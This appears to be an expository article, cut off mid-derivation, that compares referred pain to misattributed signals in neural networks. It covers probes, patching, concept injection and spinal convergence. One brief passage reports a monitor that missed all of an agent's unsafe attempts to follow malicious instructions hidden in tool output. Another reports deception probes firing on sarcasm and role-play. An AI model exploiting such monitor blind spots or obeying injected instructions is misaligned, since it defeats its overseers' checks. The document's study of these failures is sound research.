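# Referred pain and misattributed signals in neural networks: when shared units make attribution unreliable

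## What does it mean to name the source of an internal signal?

Referred pain is pain felt somewhere other than where the painful stimulus acts. For example, patients may feel a heart attack in the left arm, neck, jaw or upper back as well as in the chest (Yang, Muñoz-Vergara and colleagues, 2026, *Inside-Out Mechanism of Referred Visceral Pain*). *Inferior ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction Presenting as Isolated Elbow Pain* (Galvagno, Di Franco and Evola, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man whose only complaint was a deep, vague ache in the left elbow. The emergency department took it for a muscle or joint problem, and more than three hours passed before an electrocardiogram showed a heart attack. The usual explanation for referred pain is convergence, in which several input pathways feed one downstream neuron. Nerve fibres from the heart and the arm reach the same neurons in the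 spinal cord, and the brain attributes the activity of those neurons to the arm.

A similar error occurs in artificial neural networks. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, studied a vision-language model, which takes in an image and text and answers in text. They used concept injection, which adds a vector (a list of numbers) representing a concept to the model's internal state. When they injected the concept of pizza while showing the model a photograph of a zebra, it described pizzas in the picture. The pizza signal was real, but the model's answer attributed it to the photograph.

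Both cases are misattribution, which means detecting a real signal but assigning it to the wrong source. A signal's source is the input, component or cause that produced it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do, routinely assign internal signals to sources. In the networks they study, as in the spinal cord, many pathways feed the same downstream units. The likeness to referred pain is only an analogy until researchers establish, for each method, whether those shared units cause the wrong assignments.

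### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols,

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b),$$

where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the simple function. The result $a$ is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input. Units sit in layers, each of which works on what earlier layers have computed, and the word "activation" also covers the whole vector of numbers that a layer computes.

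Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens. Each token is a word or piece of a word and occupies a token position. Gemma-3-27B, the model that described the pizzas, also turns images into tokens. Its image encoder converts each picture into 256 tokens, and its 62-layer language model processes them alongside the text.

At every token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory, because a layer adds to what is there and does not overwrite it. Two kinds of step do the adding. Attention moves information between positions: in the account that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives, an attention step reads the vectors at the current and all earlier positions and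 updates the current one. The other kind of step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the token starts with and the other terms are what each attention and MLP step has written so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling that transformers apply between steps.)

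A late layer receives only the total, with no record of which component contributed what. An experimenter can record every term of the sum while the model runs, a degree of access that biological systems do not offer, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. But even a complete record does not show what each term means. A single unit often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to people, so its activation alone does not show which of them is present.

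### Three things that "where did it come from?" can mean

Suppose a language model is translating a play, and an activation jumps at a line where a character lies. Someone who asks where the jump came from may want to know which property of the world or the text caused it, which might be the presence of a lie, just the vocabulary of betrayal, or the model's own intention to deceive. They may instead want to know which words in the input carried the signal, or which component inside the network produced it, such as a particular attention step or MLP.

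These answers can be right or wrong independently. An analyst could identify the right words and the right layer and still wrongly conclude that the model meant to deceive someone. In the zebra photograph example, an experimenter added the signal at layer 21, at the token positions that hold the image. No pizza in the scene caused it, and no patch of the photograph carried it. For the man with the sore elbow, the cause was damage to heart muscle, the carriers were nerve fibres from the heart, and the signal's origin became ambiguous at a group of neurons in the spinal cord.

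*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that attribute a model's output to features of the input, to internal components, or to examples in the training data. Attribution to training data helps explain how the network got its weights, rather than where a signal on a particular input came from. The paper also observes that all these methods rely on the same few techniques, such as perturbing something and measuring the change, so a score for a word and a score for a layer can look alike but measure different things.

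Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between describing a component by what causes it to activate and describing it by its downstream effects. Evidence for one description does not establish the other. For example, if switching a component off changes the model's answer, the component affects the answer, but the experiment has not shown what activated it.

### Readouts

A readout is any procedure that turns internal activity into a statement about it. There are five main families.

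- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "this statement is true", from a model's activations.
- **Gradient-based attribution.** Attribution gives each input or component a score for how much it contributed to an output or an internal signal, and gradient-based methods compute the score from how sensitive the result is to a very small change in each one.
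- **Ablation and activation patching.** Ablation removes a component's activation, or puts a neutral value in its place, to see what changes, while activation patching puts in the activation from another run.
- **Feature dictionaries.** A trained dictionary breaks activations down into features, which are directions in the space of possible activations, and analysts treat each feature as one unit of meaning.
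- **The model's own report.** The experimenter asks the model, in ordinary language, what is going on inside it.

The families of methods differ in which meaning of "source" they address. Probes give evidence about the property, gradient methods mostly about the part of the input, and ablation and patching about the component, while a model's own report can be about anything. Feature dictionaries supply components, and a human or another model then names the property by looking at inputs on which the feature is strongly active. This last step is weaker than it looks because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, it often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

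Probing and patching also differ in the kind of evidence they give. Barez and colleagues place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal, with probes toward the correlational end. A probe can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output. Patching is causal, but its result depends on the comparison the experimenter chose. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher patches activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a prompt about the capital of France. The change in the output shows which components matter for the difference between Rome and Paris. It doesn't show how the model came to name a city, because that process is the same in both runs.

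Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw at random one case where the label applies (a positive) and one where it does not (a negative). AUROC is the chance that the positive gets the higher score, with ties counting half, or in the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

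If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A strongly reversed ranking is still informative, since flipping the sign of a score with an AUROC of 0.1 raises the AUROC to 0.9.

AUROC includes no threshold for raising an alarm. Gao tested a monitor meant to warn when an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed for a 5% false-alarm budget, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and therefore classes the test as too small.) AUROC also does not identify the source of a signal. A high value shows that the score rises and falls with the label on the test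 data, but any other property that does so would give the same number.

### Misattribution, misses and false alarms

Misattribution occurs when the readout registers a signal that is present but attributes it to the wrong source. This differs from a miss, where the readout fails to register a signal that is present, and from a false alarm, where it registers a signal that is absent.

The experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues contain all of these errors. The pizzas are a misattribution. When the question about injected thoughts came before the question about the picture, the same model reported no injections. A further intervention recovered the correct concept in 39% of trials, so the model had failed to report a signal that was available. A different model, InternVL3.5-8B, reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 images when nothing had been injected.

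The same mistaken report can count as a different error depending on which signal is being checked. Some of InternVL3.5-8B's false reports named associations with the object in view, such as "ripe" for an apple. Such a report is a false alarm about injected vectors. But the picture may well have activated something related to ripeness, and if so, the model attributed a real signal to the experimenter when it came from the picture. Similarly, when pain from the heart is diagnosed as an elbow problem, an audit of elbow diagnoses would record a false alarm and an audit of heart diagnoses would record a miss, but neither would show that both errors were the same event. A test for misattribution therefore has to vary the signal and its source separately and score the answer on both. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this by checking which concept the model named and whether it called that concept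 seen or injected.

A misattribution is easily mistaken for a miss. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied truth probes in models that lie to some questioners. When one probe's AUROC fell far below 0.5, another could still recover the true answer from the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Such a score would also be expected if the probe tracked the answer the task prescribed instead of the true one.

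### Why the wrong source leads to the wrong repair

People respond to a signal according to where they think it comes from. Tang, Hu and Han (2026), in *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, interviewed 16 heart attack patients in Qingdao, China, and 12 of them had not connected their first symptoms with the heart. One assumed he had pulled a muscle and tried massage. Another lay in his car taking stomach pills. The study recruited only patients who had reached hospital at least two hours after symptoms began, so it can't be used to estimate how common this mistake is among heart attack patients in general, but it does show that the mistake can lead patients to respond with treatments that could not have helped.

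Developers now base similar decisions on interpretability readouts. Probes started out as diagnostic tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how recent work has turned them into active safety monitors. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, characters such as a medieval peasant who could not know better, and requests to translate a deceptive line. The probes often fired, although nothing in these prompts called for an intent to deceive. If a safety monitor raised a "deception" alarm in a case like these, a developer who trusted the label might retrain the model to be more honest when it was the probe that needed fixing.

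Researchers disagree about the source of object hallucination, in which a vision-language model describes things that are not in the picture, and so they propose different remedies. *NoLan* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, its image encoder still carried accurate information about which objects were present. It proposes suppressing language priors, the expectations that the text side of the model brings to any picture. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) attributes hallucination to the visual features and proposes fine-tuning to improve them. Its evidence comes from varying the quality of the encoder in the same family of models. Worse encoders lowered accuracy on questions about whether an object is present, and a stronger encoder raised it. Accuracy was 0.822 with one weaker encoder and 0.864 with the stronger one.

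The findings are compatible. An encoder's output can contain information that a classifier can detect but that is too faint for the language model to use. A better encoder's higher average also doesn't show that the encoder caused any particular failure. Choosing between the repairs would require tracing the signal through individual failures.

A readout may detect the right thing without showing where to intervene. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the activations of seven language models along the directions that probes had used to detect hallucination. The correction rate was 0% in every model. The probes may still have detected hallucination correctly, since a direction can reliably accompany an error without causing it.

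## Why is some pain felt away from its source?

In referred pain, damaged tissue sends a real signal, but the person feels the pain somewhere else. Physiologists have traced this signal from the tissue to find where the error in location arises, and most place it at the first synapse in the spinal cord.

### From the heart to the brain

When heart muscle gets too little blood, it releases substances such as adenosine and bradykinin, which excite nerve endings in the heart. These endings belong to afferent fibres, which carry signals toward the spinal cord and brain. Each fibre's cell body is in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory neurons beside the spine. According to *Pain from Internal Organs and Headache* (Affaitati, Costantini and colleagues, 2024), most of these cell bodies are level with the second to sixth thoracic (chest) segments of the cord, though some are as high as the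 lowest neck segment or as low as the ninth thoracic.

The fibres end in the dorsal horn, the part of the cord's grey matter nearest the back. *Silent Myocardial Ischemia* emphasizes their connections with lamina I, the outermost layer. Only about 5% of the neurons in this layer are projection neurons, which send their output to the brain, according to Safronov and Szucs (2024) in *Novel aspects of signal processing in lamina I*. The rest are local-circuit neurons, which excite or inhibit their neighbours. One main route to the brain is the spinothalamic tract. Most of its axons cross to the other side of the cord and run up to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which relays the signal to several areas of the cortex. Pain signals from the arm take the same route.

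Organs send far fewer sensory fibres to the spinal cord than skin and muscle do. *Drug Management of Visceral Pain* puts their share at 7% of the sensory cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia, and *The Pain System in Oesophageal Disorders* adds that these few fibres end diffusely, over several segments of the cord. Pain from an organ therefore tends to be vague at first. Affaitati and colleagues describe an early stage in which patients feel a dull ache near the midline of the chest or abdomen, in much the same place whichever organ is affected, often with nausea and sweating. Later in the attack, or in a subsequent one, the pain moves to the body wall (the skin, muscles and joints), where it is easier to locate but is felt away from the organ causing it.

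### The convergence-projection account

According to the leading explanation, now called convergence-projection, some spinal neurons receive signals from both an organ and the body wall. Such a neuron fires when either input is strong enough, but its impulses don't indicate which one triggered them, and the brain attributes them to the body wall. Jin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Referred pain*, compare this arrangement to crossed telephone lines. Laursen (1999), in *Induction and modulation of referred muscle pain in humans*, traces the explanation to Sturge in 1883 and Ross in 1888. Ruch built on their ideas in 1961.

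This explains where referred pain is felt. The heart and the inner arm share segments of the spinal cord, as do the kidney and the loin. It also explains why referred pain grows with the original pain, since both depend on the same input.

But shared neurons alone don't explain why a heart attack can hurt in the arm, while a pulled arm muscle doesn't feel like a heart attack. Affaitati and colleagues attribute this difference to memory. Over a lifetime, people have many more pains from skin and muscle than from organs, so when a shared neuron fires, the brain assumes the pain comes from skin or muscle. This reasoning has the form of a probability calculation, with past experience supplying the starting odds. On this view, the assumption is sensible but fails in the rare case of a heart attack.

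The proposal that the brain learns the likely source of pain from experience is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with an observation in the same review. If it were right, people with repeated attacks from one organ should get better at locating the pain. Something closer to the reverse happens, since pain that was vague and central in a first attack may be referred to the body wall in later ones. But repeated attacks could also make the spinal neurons more excitable, which might hide any learning, so the pattern of attacks alone cannot settle the question.

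### Neurons that serve two tissues

Researchers can test for convergence by recording from a single neuron while they stimulate one tissue and then the other. *Neural Mechanisms That Underlie Angina-Induced Referred Pain in the Trigeminal Nerve Territory* describes how Foreman and colleagues did this for the heart. They recorded from spinothalamic neurons in an anaesthetised primate while they blocked a coronary artery or put pain-producing chemicals into the sac around the heart. The neurons lay in the first five thoracic segments and two neck segments of the spinal cord. Input from the heart converged there with input from the chest and upper arm, where people with angina commonly feel their pain.

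Sharing of this kind seems to be common. Honda, in *Visceral and somatic afferent convergence onto neurons near the central canal*, recorded from 160 neurons at the lower end of the spinal cord in cats. Of these, 48% responded only to stimulation of the body wall, 6% only to stretching of the bladder or colon, and 46% to both. In other experiments, the shared proportion ranged from about 40% to 75%. Levichkina, Pigareva and colleagues (2022), in *Somatovisceral Convergence in Sleep-Wake Cycle*, suspect that even these figures are too low, because each experiment stimulates only one or two organs. According to *What is different about spinal pain?*, a single neuron that serves the low back can receive input from muscles, ligaments, discs, joints, skin and internal organs.

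Most of the older recordings came from electrodes outside the neuron, which detect its impulses but miss inputs too weak to make it fire. Luz and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015, in work that Safronov and Szucs review. They removed the thoracic spinal cord from young rodents in one piece, with two nerves still attached: an intercostal nerve, which serves the body wall between the ribs, and the splanchnic nerve, which serves the abdominal organs. They shone infrared light at a slant across the surface to see individual lamina I neurons. They then sealed a fine glass pipette onto one neuron at a time to measure even small changes inside it, and stimulated each nerve in turn.

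Thin fibres from both nerves connected directly to the same lamina I neurons. Some of these were projection neurons, which send signals straight to the brain, and either nerve alone could reliably trigger impulses in some of them. The two pathways therefore merge at their first synapse in the central nervous system.

Some neurons in the same experiment fired only in response to the organ nerve. The body-wall nerve had no effect on some of these, excited others too weakly to trigger an impulse, and inhibited others. Safronov and Szucs think this inhibition may explain the old observation that a strong irritant on the skin can suppress pain from an organ. Other neurons received weak input from both nerves but did not fire in response to either.

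Fernandes and colleagues later examined whether lamina I neurons in the upper neck segments receive direct input from the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face and the membranes around the brain, and the second cervical nerve, which serves the back of the head. Half of the neurons received direct input from both nerves, 35% only from the cervical nerve, and 11% only from the trigeminal. Only about half of the shared neurons fired in response to either nerve, so roughly a quarter of all the neurons were fully ambiguous, as convergence-projection requires.

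These recordings show that some neurons receive signals from both an organ and the body wall, but they cannot show the brain misreading those signals, because an isolated cord has no brain attached. Neurons with a single source also send, or help to send, activity that distinguishes the organ from the body wall. A brain that compared this activity with that of the shared neurons could in principle locate the source correctly. Shared neurons alone therefore do not make referred pain unavoidable. Either the single-source neurons contribute too little, or the brain does not make full use of them.

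### Producing referred pain in volunteers

Deep muscle pain can also be felt away from its source, and experimenters can safely cause it in volunteers on demand, unlike a heart attack. Kellgren and Lewis introduced the standard method in 1938, an injection of strong salt solution into a muscle. Local pain begins after about 20 seconds, and referred pain follows about 20 seconds later. The method produces referred pain in 40 to 85% of people, but a single injection hurts for several minutes, and experimenters can't repeat it at exactly the same spot.

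Laursen used electricity to cause pain that could be turned on and off. The current passed through needles inserted 15 millimetres into the tibialis anterior, the muscle at the front of the shin, in 18 healthy people. Of these, 94% felt pain around the needles, and 78% also felt pain at the front of the ankle, where nothing had touched them. They most often described the pain at the needles as "drawing" and the pain at the ankle as "sharp" or "taut".

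The ankle pain needed a significantly stronger current than the shin pain. It also tended to start later, though the timing varied much more than with salt. In some conditions the two pains began together, and in others the ankle pain began an average of 43 seconds after the shin pain. In some trials, one subject felt pain at the ankle before the sensation in the shin became painful.

The rate of stimulation matters as well as its strength. In an experiment by Torebjörk and colleagues, cited by Laursen, referred pain required 0.7 volts from electrodes inside a nerve at one to three pulses a second, but only 0.22 volts at 10 to 100. The effects of closely spaced pulses evidently add up. A shared neuron that sums its inputs over time would produce this result, and so would a neuron that becomes more excitable as stimulation continues.

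Unlike the man with the sore elbow, most of these volunteers felt pain in the correct place as well as in a wrong one. Referral in muscle adds a second location rather than replacing the first, as if some of the neurons that the muscle drives represented the shin and others the ankle.

### Numbing the place that hurts, and numbing the source

If a shared neuron makes pain from the shin feel as if it is in the ankle, numbing the ankle should leave most of that pain. Laursen tested this in two experiments. In the first, 14 people wore an anaesthetic cream over the painful area for 90 minutes and a placebo cream in another session. The anaesthetic cut the referred pain by 22.7%. Because the cream reaches only about five millimetres down, the second experiment, on 12 people, blocked every nerve fibre from the area with an inflated cuff around the leg and an injection of lidocaine into a vein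 of the foot. Referred pain had fallen by about 40% by the time the myelinated fibres (the faster ones, with an insulating sheath) stopped working, and blocking the slow fibres as well made no further difference.

People still felt more than half of the pain in a part of the leg that could send no signals, which is strong evidence that the pain does not simply originate there. Background activity in other nerve fibres may explain the 40% drop. Pain-sensing fibres in healthy skin are inactive at rest, but Laursen points out that others, such as those that respond to temperature, are not. If their steady activity reaches the shared neuron, it adds to the input from the muscle, and blocking it lowers the total. Unlike in the cream experiment, subjects given the full block could tell that their foot was numb, so some of the drop may reflect what they expected.

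Earlier attempts had given contradictory results, of which Laursen lists several:

| Year | Where the pain began | Area without sensation | Effect on referred pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Phrenic nerve, pinched (9 people) | Skin at the shoulder | Little or none |
| 1938 | Forearm muscles, salt injection (1 person) | Parts of the hand | Pain unchanged, tenderness gone |
| 1943 | Heart (2 patients with pain in an amputated left arm) | Nerves that had served the arm | Pain gone or much reduced |
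| 1949 | Cervix, electric current (at least 4 people) | Skin below the navel | Gone at low currents, reduced or unchanged at higher ones |
| 1954 | Ligament in the neck, salt injection (1 person) | The whole arm | Unchanged or slightly weaker |

Very few people were tested, and the blocks differed in depth. Still, the 1949 result suggests a possible explanation for the contradictions. With a weak current, the organ's input may have fired the shared neurons only when combined with input from the skin, while a strong current could fire them without it. If so, whether numbing the site where pain is felt relieves it depends on how strongly the true source stimulates the spinal cord.

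*Effects of Intramuscular Anesthesia on the Expression of Primary and Referred Pain* (2009) reports the opposite experiment, numbing the source. Fifteen people received a salt injection in the same shin muscle and then, 90 seconds later, either more salt or the anaesthetic lignocaine through the same tube. After lignocaine, the muscle pain was gone within seven and a half minutes. The referred pain faded along with it in 13 of the 15 people, and total pain fell by an average of 74% in both places.

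Together with Laursen's figures, this result suggests that referred pain depends more on the source than on the area where it is felt. Numbing the muscle reduced the distant pain by about three quarters, while numbing the distant site reduced it by two fifths at most. The two experiments used different stimuli, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Jin and colleagues cite a similar contrast from Hockaday and Whitty's 1967 study, where blocking the source abolished referred pain and blocking the referred area reduced it less consistently.

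In the other two people, however, the referred pain continued after the muscle had stopped hurting. A signal passed along a fixed connection should stop when its input stops, so something in the nervous system seems to have kept their referred pain going by itself, at least for a while.

### What fixed wiring can explain

Laursen objects that simple convergence-projection does not explain why referred pain is delayed, why it has a higher threshold, or why it seems to spread in only one direction. Pain in the shin muscle spreads to the ankle, but nobody has shown the reverse.

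Two of these look weaker than Laursen makes them. If the brain always attributes a particular shared neuron's activity to the ankle, then a shin injury will sometimes be felt at the ankle, but an ankle injury will still be felt at the ankle, so referral will go only one way. The higher threshold follows if the muscle's connection to the "ankle" neurons is weaker than its connection to the "shin" neurons, and Safronov and Szucs report unequal connections of this sort. In the lower cord, about a quarter of the neurons in the outer part of lamina I receive some input from the opposite side of the body, always alongside a stronger input from their own side. That may be why mirror-image pain, which people feel on the uninjured side, is usually milder than the pain on the injured side.

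The delay before referred pain starts is a more serious problem. By Safronov and Szucs's figures, a direct connection between neighbouring lamina I neurons acts within 1 to 12 milliseconds, so a delay of 20 or 40 seconds requires something that builds up. In some of Laursen's trials, however, the ankle hurt as soon as the shin did. Some connections probably work from the start, while others have to be activated first.

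Fixed wiring is least able to explain the changes at the referred site itself. The area often becomes tender, so that light pressure hurts, whereas an error of location would move the pain without affecting the tissue. Simple addition of signals at a shared neuron could explain tenderness during an attack, because a neuron already close to firing needs only a little input from the skin. It could not explain why, as Affaitati and colleagues report, the back muscles of people who have had kidney stones may stay abnormally sensitive for years after the stone has gone. The muscle in such areas also becomes thinner, and the tissue under the skin becomes thicker.

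Referred pain does not always come with tenderness. Laursen found no change in sensitivity at the ankle, and other experiments on muscle pain have found increased, unchanged or reduced sensitivity to pressure. In the 1938 experiment in the table, anaesthetic removed the tenderness but not the pain. Affaitati and colleagues therefore treat referred pain without tenderness as a separate and usually earlier stage, and think convergence-projection adequately explains only that stage.

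### Connections that change

MacKenzie proposed an alternative in 1893, now known as convergence-facilitation. He argued that input from a diseased organ creates an "irritable focus" in the spinal cord, which amplifies ordinary signals from the skin and muscles until the person feels them as pain. The idea fell out of favour largely because MacKenzie also held that organs cannot produce pain themselves. It has since returned under the name central sensitisation, an increase in the excitability of spinal neurons after strong or prolonged input.

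Unlike convergence-projection, MacKenzie's theory holds that the fibres carrying the pain come from the place where it hurts, and that input from the organ only amplifies their signals. A pure version of the theory therefore predicts that a complete block of the referred site will abolish the pain, but in Laursen's volunteers such a block only reduced the pain. A mixture of the two mechanisms would explain the partial reduction. Facilitation also explains the delay and tenderness much better than fixed wiring does, since both would follow if the cord takes time to become sensitised.

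Mense proposed a more specific version in 1994. Animal recordings had shown that a dorsal horn neuron that responded to only one patch of muscle could begin responding to other patches some distance away within minutes of a painful stimulus to the first. Mense inferred that the neuron already had connections from those other places, too weak to have any effect, and that the painful input had made them effective. The weak inputs that Luz and colleagues later measured in lamina I are good candidates for these latent connections. Mense's explanation also fits a drug study in which ketamine, which blocks a type of receptor that helps spinal neurons keep firing, reduced referred pain in 14 people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain.

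Laursen finds the idea convincing but also presents evidence against it. New responsive areas took minutes to appear in the animals, whereas referred pain can appear in seconds. The new areas also lay nearer to the trunk than the original area, but pain in healthy volunteers usually spreads toward the hand or foot. Patients with fibromyalgia or whiplash injuries feel referred pain in both directions, so perhaps the full effect occurs only in people already in pain. In healthy people, working connections and summation may be enough to explain referred pain.

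### Accounts that place the ambiguity elsewhere

The shared unit may lie outside the spinal cord. In 1948 Sinclair, Weddell and Feindel suggested that a single sensory neuron might have one branch in an organ and another in the skin, which would make its impulses ambiguous before they reached the cord. Such neurons exist. Jin and colleagues report that researchers injected one fluorescent dye into a spinal disc and another into the groin of rats, and found both dyes in the same cells. But physiologists generally regard these neurons as rare, and a branched fibre would not explain a delay or different thresholds. *Enkephalin-encoding herpes simplex virus-1 decreases inflammation and hotplate sensitivity*, an animal study of pancreatitis, compares the branched-axon theory with convergence at a central site and concludes that its results support central convergence.

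Theobald argued in 1949 that signals from the injured area and the referred area add together higher up, in the brain. Apkarian and colleagues later combined work on monkeys with computer simulations and identified several pathways that converge on neurons in and below the cortex. Laursen objects that numbing the referred site reduces the pain, so a purely central mechanism can't be the whole explanation. This is weak evidence against Theobald, whose account includes input from the referred site. Convergence in the brain and convergence in the cord predict nearly the same results in every numbing experiment described above, and recordings from the cord can't rule out further mixing above it. The argument for the cord is that signals have been shown to mix there first.

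Jin and colleagues are more doubtful about another brain-based theory, which says that referred sensations arise when the cortex reorganises and the area for one body part takes over its neighbour's. Referred sensations also occur in people whose cortical areas for the two parts remain separate.

### When the skin becomes a source

All of these theories explain how a person could feel pain in healthy tissue, but the tissue may not stay healthy. Yang and colleagues describe a mechanism in which signals from a diseased organ excite the spinal cord endings of nerve fibres that come from the skin. Impulses then travel backwards along those fibres to the skin, where the fibres release substances that widen small blood vessels and make them leak. The skin becomes inflamed and more sensitive without being injured.

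Wesselmann and Lai provided the first key evidence in 1997, when they inflamed the uterus in rats and injected a blue dye that binds to a protein in the blood. The dye leaked out and left blue spots on the skin in the region whose nerves share spinal segments with the uterus. Later experiments found comparable patterns with other organs. For a systematic review, Yang and colleagues had screened 536 records by August 2025 and found 13 eligible studies, all in animals. They published their protocol in April 2026 and planned to have results that autumn.

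Affaitati and colleagues describe a related loop in which input from the organ also excites motor neurons. These neurons keep the muscles at the referred site contracted, and the contraction excites pain fibres there. A parallel reflex through the sympathetic nerves would explain the thickened tissue under the skin.

Where either process occurs, part of the pain is no longer misattributed. The organ started the trouble, but the skin or muscle has become a second source of pain, and the patient locates that pain correctly. Neither process can fully explain referred pain, because the two heart patients of 1943 felt pain in an arm that no longer existed, and Laursen's volunteers felt it in a foot that could send no signals. But when a patient has had the same organ pain for months, a physician who finds a tender, altered muscle may have found a real local problem as well as a referred one.

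### The same fibres, awake and asleep

If about half of the recorded neurons are shared, it is surprising that the brain does not constantly confuse the organs with the body wall. Levichkina and colleagues suggest that it separates the two by time. During waking hours, the shared fibres carry mostly signals from movement and touch. In sleep, the muscles go quiet while the organs stay active, so the same fibres would then carry mostly signals from the organs.

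To test this, the researchers recorded from the dorsal columns of freely moving rabbits. This pathway runs along the back of the spinal cord and is separate from the spinothalamic tract. The fibres fired while the animals moved and stopped when they rested awake. Many started again in slow-wave sleep, the deep stage without rapid eye movements. Of 143 units in four rabbits, firing returned completely in 66, about halfway in 55, and not at all in 22. In a second experiment, on two rabbits, some fibres responded to a mild current through the abdomen only during waking, and others only during sleep. Both kinds also responded to stimulation of the body wall when the animal was awake.

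The recordings fit the proposal but don't prove it. Levichkina and colleagues infer that the firing in sleep comes from the organs because the muscles are still. The current they used passes across the whole abdomen, so it stimulates much more than any one organ. It was also deliberately too mild to hurt, so the experiment is relevant to how the brain might keep the two kinds of signal apart in ordinary life but provides little evidence about how it fails to in a heart attack. Numbing the nerves from the organs while the animal sleeps would be a more direct test. If the firing stopped, that would show it came from the organs.

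## When does a shared unit hide which input drove it?

A light-sensitive cell in the eye is ambiguous in much the same way as a spinal neuron that serves two tissues. Its only output is an electrical current whose size depends on both the wavelength and the intensity of the light. A light at the wavelength to which the cell is most sensitive produces the same current as a light twice as strong at a wavelength where the cell is half as sensitive, so nobody could tell the two apart from that cell alone. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* calls this the "principle of univariance". People can usually tell the two lights apart because the brain compares cells with different sensitivities.

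The source of a signal is identifiable when the available evidence fits only one answer. Whether a shared unit hides its source therefore depends on what else the reader has to go on. (A reader here is any person, program or later stage of processing that has to name the source.)

### A reader with one unit

Suppose that 100 painful events happen, 90 in the skin and 10 in an organ, and that one unit receives input from both. It fires in 50% of skin events and 90% of organ events, which makes 45 firings from the skin and 9 from the organ. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real nerves. A reader that sees only whether the unit fired can work out the odds with Bayes' rule, which weights how readily each source makes the unit fire by how common that source is:

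$$P(\text{skin} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{45}{54} \approx 0.83.$$

A reader that always answers "skin" is right on 83% of firings but wrong on all nine that come from the organ. No other rule based on this unit alone is right more often. A reader that answered "organ" at random one time in six, to match the organ's true share of firings, would be right only 72% of the time.

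The unit responds more readily to the organ, so each firing raises the odds that the organ caused it by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But skin events are nine times as common, so the odds are still five to one for the skin. "Organ" would be the better answer only if organ events made up more than about 36% of the total.

The reader's 83% accuracy holds only for this mix of events. If half the events came from the organ, as might happen in a hospital ward, the unit would fire 25 times for the skin and 45 times for the organ. A reader that still attributed every firing to the skin, the default it learned from the old mix, would then be right on only 36% of firings.

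The reader could also avoid the error by reporting a probability. "Organ, 17%" correctly summarizes the evidence in the original mix. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes a model of perception that works this way, using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a visual signal and a signal from the balance organs have a common cause, without forcing a choice. People with referred pain, however, feel it in a particular place.

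The evidence that the brain learns such a default is better for touch than for pain. Elmas, Medendorp and Miller (2026), in *Distinct prior expectations shape tactile and proprioceptive localization*, found that prior expectations influence where people locate a touch in space, and that people use different expectations to locate the body part itself.

### A second unit

Now add a second unit that fires in 80% of organ events and 5% of skin events. Assume that the two units are independent given the source, meaning that once the source is fixed, whether one fires has no bearing on whether the other does. On average, both fire in 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 organ events and 90 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.25 skin events, so

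$$P(\text{organ} \mid \text{both fire}) = \frac{7.2}{7.2 + 2.25} \approx 0.76.$$

When the shared unit fires alone, the probability that the organ drove it falls to 0.04. A reader that attributes the firing to the organ when both units fire, and to the skin when only the shared unit fires, is right on 92.5% of the 54 firings and on 80% of those driven by the organ.

The improvement comes entirely from the extra evidence, since the shared unit is as ambiguous as before. The source is still not strictly identifiable, because either answer remains possible. The gain also depends on the two units responding independently to skin events. If every skin event that set off the second unit also set off the shared one, both would fire in 4.5 skin events, and the probability that the organ was the source would be 0.62 instead of 0.76.

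### A reader that can see the inputs

Interpretability researchers can usually go further than adding a second unit, because they can record what enters the shared unit and look up its weights. Let $s$ be the signal from the skin and $v$ the signal from the organ (the viscera), and suppose that the unit computes

$$z = 2s + 3v.$$

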